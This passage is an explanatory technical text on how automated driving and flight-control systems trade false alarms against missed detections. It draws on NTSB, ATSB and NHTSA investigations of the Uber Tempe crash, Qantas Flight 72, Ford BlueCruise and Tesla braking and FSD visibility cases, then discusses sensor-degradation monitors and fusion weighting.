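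Less rigid rules cause less delay. A car that brakes after two alarms in any three successive readings can react after 0.1 s and tolerates one miss. If false alarms are independent, it brakes needlessly about once every 1,400 hours. Abraham Wald's sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive readings until the product rises above an upper limit and the car brakes, or falls below a lower limit and the car dismisses the alarm. One very high score can trigger braking at once, but middling scores must accumulate over several readings. For given error rates, this test needs the fewest readings on average, but the proof assumes that readings are independent, and glare, fog and shadows violate that assumption.

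Fixed rules for discounting suspicious data contributed to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 and to the sudden dives of a Qantas airliner in 2008. Low-pass filters, which smooth out rapid changes, also reduce false reactions but make the system slower to respond.

### Failing to brake

Ford chose to accept some missed detections to avoid false alarms. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two night-time crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The first car hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at about 74 mph (120 km/h). The second hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia at about 72 mph and pushed it into another car.

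Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told investigators that the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and that needless sudden braking affects the surrounding traffic. In detection theory terms, Ford set the threshold for stationary vehicles so high that no score can exceed it.

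Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, still works at those speeds, but it needs high confidence from the camera and radar together. In Philadelphia, the camera detected no threat. The combined camera and radar data revealed the stopped car 0.4 s before impact, but with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. The collision warning has a lower threshold, which makes sense because a needless beep does far less harm than needless emergency braking. It requested an alert in the last 0.2 s, too late for any driver to react.

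A lower braking threshold at that moment would not have prevented the crash either. Full braking for 0.4 s slows a car by at most about 9 mph. The car needed to recognise the obstacle earlier, and greater confidence in the same late reading would have changed little.

Braking that starts too late to avoid a crash can still save lives if it slows the car enough before impact. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began hard braking 146 feet (45 m) away. Its report cites crash data that put the risk of serious or fatal injury in such rear-end collisions at about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. The harm from a missed detection therefore depends on how long the miss lasts, which a single value of M does not account for.

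The NTSB attributes both crashes mainly to the drivers, one of whom was distracted and the other impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. It lists the San Antonio car's failure to detect the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause. Neither crash is evidence of accidental noise, but they show how dangerous a high threshold becomes when the driver who is supposed to catch the system's misses is not watching.

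A new US rule, FMVSS 127, limits how far manufacturers can go in this direction. It requires emergency braking to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, day and night, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph. The deadline for most new cars is September 2029. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a review by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the US Department of Transportation was preparing in March 2026 to propose giving manufacturers two more years.

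### Braking for nothing

The largest public record of needless braking concerns Tesla. On 16 February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of "phantom braking" in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counts 354 complaints by then. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

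The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records. It lists no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds although the lane ahead was clear, and the driver then pressed the accelerator to override the system. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely. NHTSA cites a "low demonstrated hazard" as a reason for closing the case, but adds that the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

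Simple arithmetic suggests why these slowdowns rarely cause collisions. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap shrinks by the loss of speed times the delay. For a loss of 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and a slow reaction of 1.2 s, the gap shrinks by 8 m. A vehicle following one second behind at 30 m/s has a large enough gap, 30 m. If the car in front brakes to a standstill, however, the gap shrinks by 36 m, and the vehicles collide. A heavy lorry usually cannot brake as hard as a car, so it needs a larger gap.

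The good record also depended on drivers who noticed the mistake and pressed the accelerator. A car without a supervising driver would have to correct itself, so the absence of crashes here is weak evidence that fully automated cars would be safe.

Many complaints described sunny roads with shadows. A shadow is an accurate part of the image, so the error may lie in the model's interpretation and not in sensor noise. Some of the patterns in Tesla's data also matched its change in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone, which would have removed an independent check on the camera. The investigation did not establish either explanation.

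Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to fix the problem. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The decline is consistent with a successful repair, but the number of complaints also varied with publicity, including the opening of the investigation, so it only roughly indicates how often the cars braked for nothing.

### Two Teslas stopped on freeways

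Two fatal crashes in October 2025, linked to driver assistance only in August 2026, show how dangerous a stationary car on a fast road can be. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. WKMG ClickOrlando's *Deltona man killed when big rig strikes Tesla stopped on I-4* (2025) reported that a lorry driver tried to avoid the car but hit it from behind. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. Troopers did not know why the car had stopped, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025).

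At about 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup truck hit another 2020 Model 3 from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and killed the Tesla's driver. In *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, Lambert (2026) matched this crash to a report that Tesla filed with NHTSA. The report lists the Tesla's speed as 0 mph and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

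Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes a report with the same two entries for the Florida crash. The electric-vehicle news site matched the report to the crash by the city, the vehicle, the month and a time within minutes of the one troopers gave, which makes the match convincing. However, Tesla blacked out the description of the crash and the software version, so the public file does not show why the car stopped.

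Electrek suggests phantom braking or a medical emergency as possible causes. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* adds that the drivers may have fallen asleep and that the system may then have stopped the cars. The NHTSA investigation cannot determine the cause because it did not include cars from the 2020 model year. Its findings are weak evidence against phantom braking, since the cars in those complaints slowed down without stopping completely. But the two explanations may overlap, because a driver who was asleep or ill could not have pressed the accelerator to keep phantom braking from stopping the car.

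No investigator has traced either stop to sensor noise, so the crashes cannot serve as examples of noise causing deaths. They are evidence about the cost F in the threshold formula, because a needless stop may delay a car by a few seconds on a quiet street but can kill people in a fast lane at night. Stopping is therefore not always safe, and a system that is unsure about an obstacle also needs to know what is behind the car.

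## Two accidents involving noise filters

One simple noise filter is a rule that makes software briefly ignore a suspicious reading. Investigators reconstructed the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, and the 2008 dives of Qantas Flight 72 in enough detail to show what such a filter did, moment by moment, in each.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with a human operator in the driver's seat. Street lamps lit the dry road, and the software recorded no sensor failure. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

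| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
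| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal, so the software normally predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. But whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. If it had no likely goal for the object either, it predicted that the object would stay where it was. The woman was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but each time her label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions that showed she was moving.

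Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough. When a label lasted longer than one reading, the software predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it had no goal to assign to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 s that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. The car had travelled about 85 m since the first detection and was about 22 m from the point of impact.

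### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber delayed braking because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

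Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, so they do not show that the concern was justified.

When the one second ended, the woman was still in the car's path. The software was designed to brake up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, so it did not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 s before impact, the operator began to steer 0.02 s before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had already slowed by a few miles per hour, mainly for a planned right turn.

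A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking at 1.2 s within its own limits, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph, because the braking force could build up only slowly. Uber later allowed the force to build up four times as fast, which by the same estimate would have reduced the speed at impact to a little over 20 mph. The delay therefore removed a chance to make the crash less severe, but to prevent the crash within these limits, the software would have had to recognise the danger earlier.

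After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. That version identified the pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact and began braking more than 4 s before it. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

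Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

### Other causes of the crash

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, not the filter. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for nearly a third of the trip. Her last glance down began about 6 s before impact and lasted about 5 s. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

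The contributing causes include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, and supervisors rarely watched the videos from inside the cars. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

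Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo's simulations suggest that the standard system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. In a British track test that recreated the crash conditions with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

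The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a planned movement may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It criticizes Uber for combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and for having too few other protections. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) treats the crash as a poorly managed trade-off between speed and accuracy, but acknowledges that the case is far more complex. In 2019, prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court, according to Ryan's *What's my role?* (2024).

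### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. It suddenly pitched nose-down, then did so again, less severely, almost three minutes later. In the first dive, most of the people who were not strapped in struck the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, which made the injuries more numerous and more severe.

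The flight computers had caused both dives because they received false values for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers lower the nose. Three data units each supply a value for the angle. Two minutes before the first dive, one of them began to label some values as the wrong quantities, so it intermittently reported an angle of 50.6° when the true angle was about 2°. Flight Safety Australia's *beast in the machine* (2025) explains that the unit sent these spikes as valid data because of a limitation in its self-testing equipment.

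The flight software used no machine learning. It processed the angle of attack by fixed rules:

1. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one value differed too much from the median for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. Normally, they used the average of values 1 and 2 and limited how quickly the result could change.
3. If value 1 or value 2 differed too much from the median, they ignored the current values and held the last good result for 1.2 s.
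4. At the end of the 1.2 s, they accepted the average of values 1 and 2 once, without comparing the values with the median or limiting the change. They then returned to normal operation.

A single short spike was harmless because it was too brief to trigger the first rule, and the hold in the third rule kept it from reaching the controls. But if another spike was present exactly when the hold ended, the fourth rule let it through. On Flight 72, the computers averaged 50.6° and 2.3° to get a false angle of 26°, then moved the elevators 10° nose-down, close to the most these automatic protections could order. The captain promptly pulled back on his sidestick, but the computers did not respond to his command for about 1.8 s.

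Taking the median of the three values would have blocked the spike, since the other two units were working normally. Airbus used the median for most other quantities but not for this one, because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the aircraft, while sensor 1 is on the left. When the aircraft slips sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same direction, and the median is then one of their wrong values.

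Each computer also had a built-in check on its work, with two channels that did the same calculations using software written by different teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw.

### How the flaw arose

Airbus added the 1.2 s hold when it redesigned the rules after a test flight in December 1991. During that flight, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and an earlier version of the software rejected the correct value from sensor 1. Airbus considered 1.2 s the longest time that an aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so the new rules required a fresh value when the hold ended.

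Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. In its safety analysis, it considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them. It identified only a simultaneous failure of two units as a possible cause of a false dive. The data unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a possible fault either.

A simplified example shows how much the filter depended on spikes being rare. Suppose every spike lasts half a second. If two spikes occur at random times during a five-hour flight, the chance that the second is present when the first hold ends is about one in 18,000. But if a faulty unit produces a spike every 50 s on average, a spike will be present at the end of a hold about once every 80 minutes. The real unit's spikes were less regular. In 2006, the same unit produced spikes for about 30 minutes on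 another flight without any reported effect on the flight path, whereas in 2008 the first dive came after two minutes.

In more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, Flight 72 was the only known case in which this flaw caused a dive. The ATSB considers it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a worse accident, partly because the automatic protections were weaker or inactive near the ground, so it classifies the event as "hazardous" and not "catastrophic". One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 in 100 million hours, which is within the certification limit for hazardous failures. However, Airbus had set a stricter target of less than one in a billion hours. At that rate, the chance of one such event in 28 million hours would have been below 3%.

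The ATSB never established what triggered the fault in the data unit. It concluded that a software error, vibration and electromagnetic interference were all unlikely causes, but it lacked the evidence to confirm or rule out a particle strike on a chip. It could still explain the dives, because the computers would have responded to the spikes in the same way whatever had caused them.

Airbus removed the 1.2 s hold. According to the ATSB's safety action record, *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new software also monitors each angle-of-attack signal for inconsistency and oscillation. If it detects either, it rejects the air data from that signal's unit for the rest of the flight. Qantas had an interim version on its A330 fleet by November 2009.

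### Comparing the two filters

Uber's filter delayed the response to a real hazard and contributed to what detection theory calls a missed detection. The Airbus filter passed on a false signal and contributed to a false alarm. Making both filters stricter, or both looser, would not have fixed both problems. A longer delay in Tempe would have left even less time to brake, and without a filter the A330 would have reacted to the first spike.

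Both designs relied on assumptions about the timing of errors. Uber's delay relied on false alarms often clearing within a second, and on an attentive operator stepping in during that second if the emergency was real. As the earlier arithmetic on repeated alarms showed, waiting removes few persistent errors, and it always leaves the car less distance to stop. The Airbus hold relied on a spike ending within 1.2 s and on another being unlikely to follow at just the wrong moment. This was reasonable for isolated spikes but wrong for a faulty unit that produced them repeatedly.

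Both systems also discarded useful evidence. Several changes of label within three seconds were a sign that the classifications were unreliable, but the Uber software started over with each new label. Uber's new software kept the earlier positions. The Airbus software accepted the next value from a data unit without checking it, even though repeated spikes were a sign that the unit was failing. Airbus's new software monitored each signal's behaviour over time.

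Both designs had a weak point at the end of the waiting period. In Tempe, the hazard was still there after a second, but the software did not brake hard. On Flight 72, the software suspended its usual protections for a single reading, which was false. The ATSB recommends that designers of safety-critical functions examine how different inputs affect each mode of operation, particularly during transitions between modes. It concludes that doing this systematically would probably have revealed the Airbus flaw.

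### Lessons for learned filters

Neither accident is direct evidence of how a learned filter fails. Uber's system relied partly on machine learning, but the NTSB describes the one-second delay and the loss of earlier positions as design features, not as behaviour learned from data.

A network that receives several successive images can still learn to filter out noise. If brief flashes in its training data rarely correspond to real obstacles, it may learn to ignore an object that appears in only one or two images. This resembles a programmed delay, but no line of code sets its length, which may vary with the brightness of the scene, the type of object or the car's speed. Investigators could read Uber's one-second limit and Airbus's 1.2 s hold in the designs, but they would have to infer a learned delay from the network's behaviour.

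One way to do this is to insert artificial disturbances of different lengths and spacings and record when the output changes. The Airbus software took 25 readings a second, so there are about 31,000 combinations of two spikes of the same fixed height that each last up to a second and start up to two seconds apart. A computer could have simulated them all. A camera image contains far more values and can be disturbed in countless ways, so a similar test of a driving network can cover only a small sample.

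Training data can also contain the assumption that Airbus made. The data unit's fault occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, so even a large collection of ordinary flights would probably not include it. A network trained on those flights would be unlikely to learn that one spike can be the start of many. Engineers could add artificial sequences of spikes to the training data, but they would have to think of that pattern first.

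Fixed rules are not necessarily safer than learned ones. Engineers could inspect the Airbus rules, and the safety assessment of the flight control system ran to more than 2,000 pages, yet the flaw went undetected for about 16 years. In Tempe, a learned tracker might have done better if it had followed the woman's movement without depending on a stable label. The advantage of explicit rules is that engineers can examine them exhaustively and, once they find a flaw, change the rule responsible. Retraining a network to correct one response may alter others, so engineers would have to repeat many of their tests.

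*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security, draws three lessons from Tempe and other driving accidents. Systems should respond cautiously to unfamiliar inputs, a separate safeguard should check their actions while they run, and tests should include rare events and recovery from errors. The first lesson would have helped in Tempe only if the car had slowed for an object it could not identify, and a car that slows for every such object will also brake needlessly. The case supports the second lesson more strongly, because the Volvo already had an independent braking system that might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But such a safeguard also needs rules for rejecting noise, and they need the same scrutiny as the main system's rules.

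## Detecting degraded sensors and combining several sensors

A filter that rejects brief spikes cannot restore a view that fog has hidden for a minute. The car then has to detect that its sensors have become unreliable, so that it can slow down, warn the driver or rely more on other sensors. This is called degradation detection, and it has to work early. The example car needs 75 m to stop from 30 m/s, and it travels another 36 m if the driver takes 1.2 s to react. A useful warning therefore has to come at least 111 m, or 3.7 s, before the obstacle. Visibility in the earlier fog example was only about 100 m, so the system has to detect the fog itself, because a warning given when an obstacle comes into view would be too late.

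### Measuring image quality

The simplest monitors calculate a few numbers from each image. A large share of pixels at the maximum value of 255 suggests glare, and a narrow spread of brightness values suggests fog. A common measure of sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian across the image. The Laplacian adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. It is near zero on smooth surfaces and large at sharp edges, so its variance falls when condensation blurs the view.

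Random noise can make a blurred image score as sharp, because it also makes neighbouring pixels differ. Independent noise with a variance of σ² raises the variance of the Laplacian by 20σ² (σ² from each of the four neighbours and 16σ² from the pixel itself). Noise with a standard deviation of 7 levels, as in the dim-light example, adds 980. Programmers often treat an image as blurred if the variance is below about 100, so a blurred image taken at night could easily pass as sharp.

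An image's overall contrast may look acceptable even when fog has almost hidden a pedestrian 80 m away, because nearby road markings and vehicles fill much of the image. In the fog example, 55% of the contrast remained at 20 m but only 9% at 80 m. Contrast can also be low in a perfectly clear image, such as one of a snowy field or a concrete tunnel.

Engineers can instead train a network on images labelled as clear, foggy or affected by sun glare. The network can learn subtler signs than a single formula captures, but it may miss conditions that were rare in its training data.

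### Comparing sensors

Sensors that measure the same quantity can check each other. Suppose a camera's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian is typically off by 4 m and a radar's by 2 m. If the errors are independent, the two estimates typically differ by √(16 + 4), or about 4.5 m. If the camera's estimate is 110 m and the radar's is 80 m, they differ by 30 m, which is 6.7 times the typical difference, and one of the sensors is almost certainly wrong.

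Smaller differences are harder to judge. At ten readings a second, an alarm that goes off at three times the typical difference would produce about 97 false alarms an hour from ordinary Gaussian errors alone. Raising the limit to five times the typical difference cuts this to one every two days, but the alarm misses any disagreement under 22 m.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them does not show which one is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but two sensors that fail together can outvote a correct one. Two cameras side by side are a poor check on each other because low sun dazzles both and fog gives both the same empty view. A radar is a better check on a camera because neither condition affects radar much.

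### Prediction error as a warning

A world model is a network that has learned how its surroundings usually change, so it can predict the next sensor readings. A reading far from the prediction may be corrupted. This check doesn't need a clean copy of the image, unlike the comparison of a driving model's explanations described earlier.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested a method of this kind. Their measure is Bayesian surprise, which compares what the model expected before a reading with what it concludes afterwards:

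surprise = Σ q(z) · ln[q(z) / p(z)]

Here z is a possible state of the surroundings, p(z) and q(z) are its probabilities before and after the reading, and the sum runs over all possible states. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability that the lorry ahead will still be there in the next image. If the image shows the lorry clearly and the probability rises to 96%, the surprise is 0.001. If glare whites out the lorry and the probability falls to 10%, the surprise is 2.4.

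At each step, the software looks for the set of sensors whose combined readings cause the least surprise and uses only those readings to choose the next action. Six sensors can form 63 sets, so the researchers wrote a faster search that performed about as well as trying every set. A missing sensor would also cause surprise, so they randomly switched sensors off during training to reduce this effect.

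The tests used the CARLA driving simulator and Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The disturbances included random noise, glare, blocked views and delayed data, and the software received no information about which sensors had failed. In CARLA, as many as five sensors failed at once during tasks such as stopping at a stop sign. As the number of failures grew, the method kept more of its performance than an ordinary agent did. With Gaussian noise, it did about as well as an agent trained on noisy data, although it had not been trained on that noise. In Safety Gymnasium, it was consistently the most robust of the methods compared.

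All of these tests left at least one sensor undisturbed, so they do not show what happens when fog affects every sensor on the car. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried a single-sensor version, which rejects an image that the world model cannot reconstruct well and acts on the model's prediction until a usable image arrives. That may work for a short gap, much as tracking does, but the prediction cannot include a pedestrian who steps into the road after the camera has failed.

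Relying on surprise also has a more basic problem: rare events are surprising even when the sensors work perfectly. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van while glare blinds the camera in that direction. If the perception software interprets the glare as empty road, the camera's reading matches the prediction and the lidar's accurate reading does not. A system that chooses the least surprising sensors would then discard the lidar. Such an event might barely change the paper's main measure, the reward accumulated over thousands of steps.

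### Why a monitor can fail together with the model

Suppose a driving model misses 1% of obstacles, and its monitor fails to raise an alarm 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, both occur for one obstacle in 10,000. But if the fog that hides an obstacle from the model also makes the monitor fail in half of those cases, both occur for one obstacle in 200. The combined failure rate therefore depends much more on how the monitor performs when the model is wrong than on its average performance.

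A monitor that reads the same camera image as the model is likely to share its failures. In the fog example, the pedestrian's coat had a pixel value of 187 and the road behind it 193, a nearly uniform grey that looks much like an empty road on a dull day. A second network cannot recover information that never reached the sensor, so it can only look for other signs of fog, such as a missing horizon. If engineers trained both networks on the same recordings, with little fog in them, the monitor may not have learned those signs either.

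Prediction error is similarly poor at revealing conditions that worsen slowly. If fog thickens steadily over a minute, a camera that takes ten images a second records the change in 600 small steps. The world model predicts each image from earlier ones that are already foggy, so the prediction error stays small. Comparing successive readings from a plant sensor misses slow drift in the same way.

An independent source of information makes a shared failure less likely. For example, if a map shows a large road sign 100 m ahead but the camera does not detect it until it is 40 m away, visibility is probably poor, even if the image looks normal. This check works because the sign is expected to be visible. A monitor that only detects obstacles cannot distinguish an empty road from one where poor visibility hides the obstacles.

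### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA is investigating whether the degradation detection in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) fails to warn drivers. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision, using only cameras to perceive the road ahead. NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one crash, the Tesla hit and killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered 2.4 million vehicles and the broader question of how FSD responds to poor visibility.

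On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, as Chakraborty (2026) reported for Just Auto. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage, finds that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

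Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions in which the warning was missing or too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the driving model share camera data, so one would expect them to fail together, but NHTSA has not established that their failures in these crashes had the same cause.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It started developing an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The summary that opened the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*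 (2026), extends NHTSA's concern to the updated version. It covers 3.2 million vehicles and lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

The nine crashes do not show how often the warnings fail. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting. The count also leaves out drives when a warning came in time and the driver avoided a crash. NHTSA has since requested FSD's total monthly mileage, but calculating a crash rate for fog or glare would require the mileage driven in those conditions.

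### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how much time passes between fog or glare appearing, the system detecting it, the system alerting the driver and FSD disengaging. Those intervals determine whether the driver gets anything close to the 3.7 s in the example above.

NHTSA also asked for everything related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that Tesla had submitted in response to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The July letter calls the document "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) presents the request as aimed at the decision to remove radar. But the letter does not describe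 the document's contents, and the title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers found.

During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. NHTSA also asks how this technique works, which cars have it, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

If the term means that the network reads the sensor's raw values instead of a processed image, this approach could plausibly help. A 12-bit sensor records 4,096 levels of brightness, compared with 256 in an 8-bit image, so the raw data may still distinguish a coat from a road when both are white in the processed image. But raw data cannot restore detail in a receiver that is already full of charge, or recover light that fog has blocked, so it would not help with every kind of poor visibility.

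Several of NHTSA's requests concern the balance between false alarms and missed detections. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and requests any tests of whether drivers still notice the alert and respond. A silent yellow message makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is watching the road may overlook a correct warning. NHTSA also asks which updates reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused FSD to miss more real hazards. For two versions of the "Vision Failsafe" software, it requests the thresholds, the error counts, and the number of training and test images that show fog, glare or dust.

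The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. One is Musk's reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this may pay less attention in the conditions where the car is most likely to need their help.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those about photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". Answers about the changed alert and the Vision Failsafe software were still due on 12 August. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding since then.

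### Weighting sensors by their variance

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. If two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors and no constant offset, the most precise weighted average gives each a weight in proportion to 1/σ², the inverse of its variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The variance of the result is 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), which is smaller than that of either sensor.

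The camera has a typical error of 4 m and the radar has one of 2 m. Their variances are 16 m² and 4 m², so the camera gets 20% of the weight and the radar 80%. If the camera's estimate is 84 m and the radar's is 80 m, the combined estimate is 80.8 m, with a typical error of 1.8 m.

The calculation uses the variance the software assigns to each sensor, which may be wrong. The table shows how the combined estimate changes when fog raises the camera's true error to 20 m and the radar's error stays at 2 m.

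| Camera's stated error | Camera's true error | Camera's weight | Stated error of the combination | True error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 4 m | 20% | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |
| 4 m | 20 m | 20% | 1.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 1 m | 20 m | 80% | 0.9 m | 16.0 m |
| 20 m | 20 m | 1% | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 20 m | 4 m | 1% | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |

Understating a sensor's error is much more harmful than overstating it. If the software wrongly treats a good camera as a poor one, the combined error rises only from 1.8 to 2.0 m, because the radar still provides a measurement. Treating a poor camera as a good one can make the combined estimate far worse than the radar alone, and the estimate's stated error does not reflect the problem. A camera with a stated error of 4 m makes the combined estimate worse than the radar alone once the camera's true error exceeds 6 m.

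A constant error in one sensor also shifts the combined estimate. If fog makes the camera overestimate the distance to the pedestrian by 30 m, the combined estimate is 86 m instead of 80 m. The car's stopping margin then appears to be 11 m when it is really 5 m.

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of combining sensors. If the errors of this camera and radar had a correlation of 0.5, the weights of 20% and 80% would produce a typical error of 2.1 m, slightly worse than the radar alone, and the best weight for the camera would be zero.

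### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

In an August 2025 post on X, Musk defended Tesla's use of only cameras, writing that lidar and radar reduce safety because the car has to decide which sensor to follow when they contradict the cameras. The argument for combining sensors is that different sensors fail under different conditions. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* that lidar measures depth and works in a wide range of lighting, while cameras supply the colour and texture that lidar lacks.

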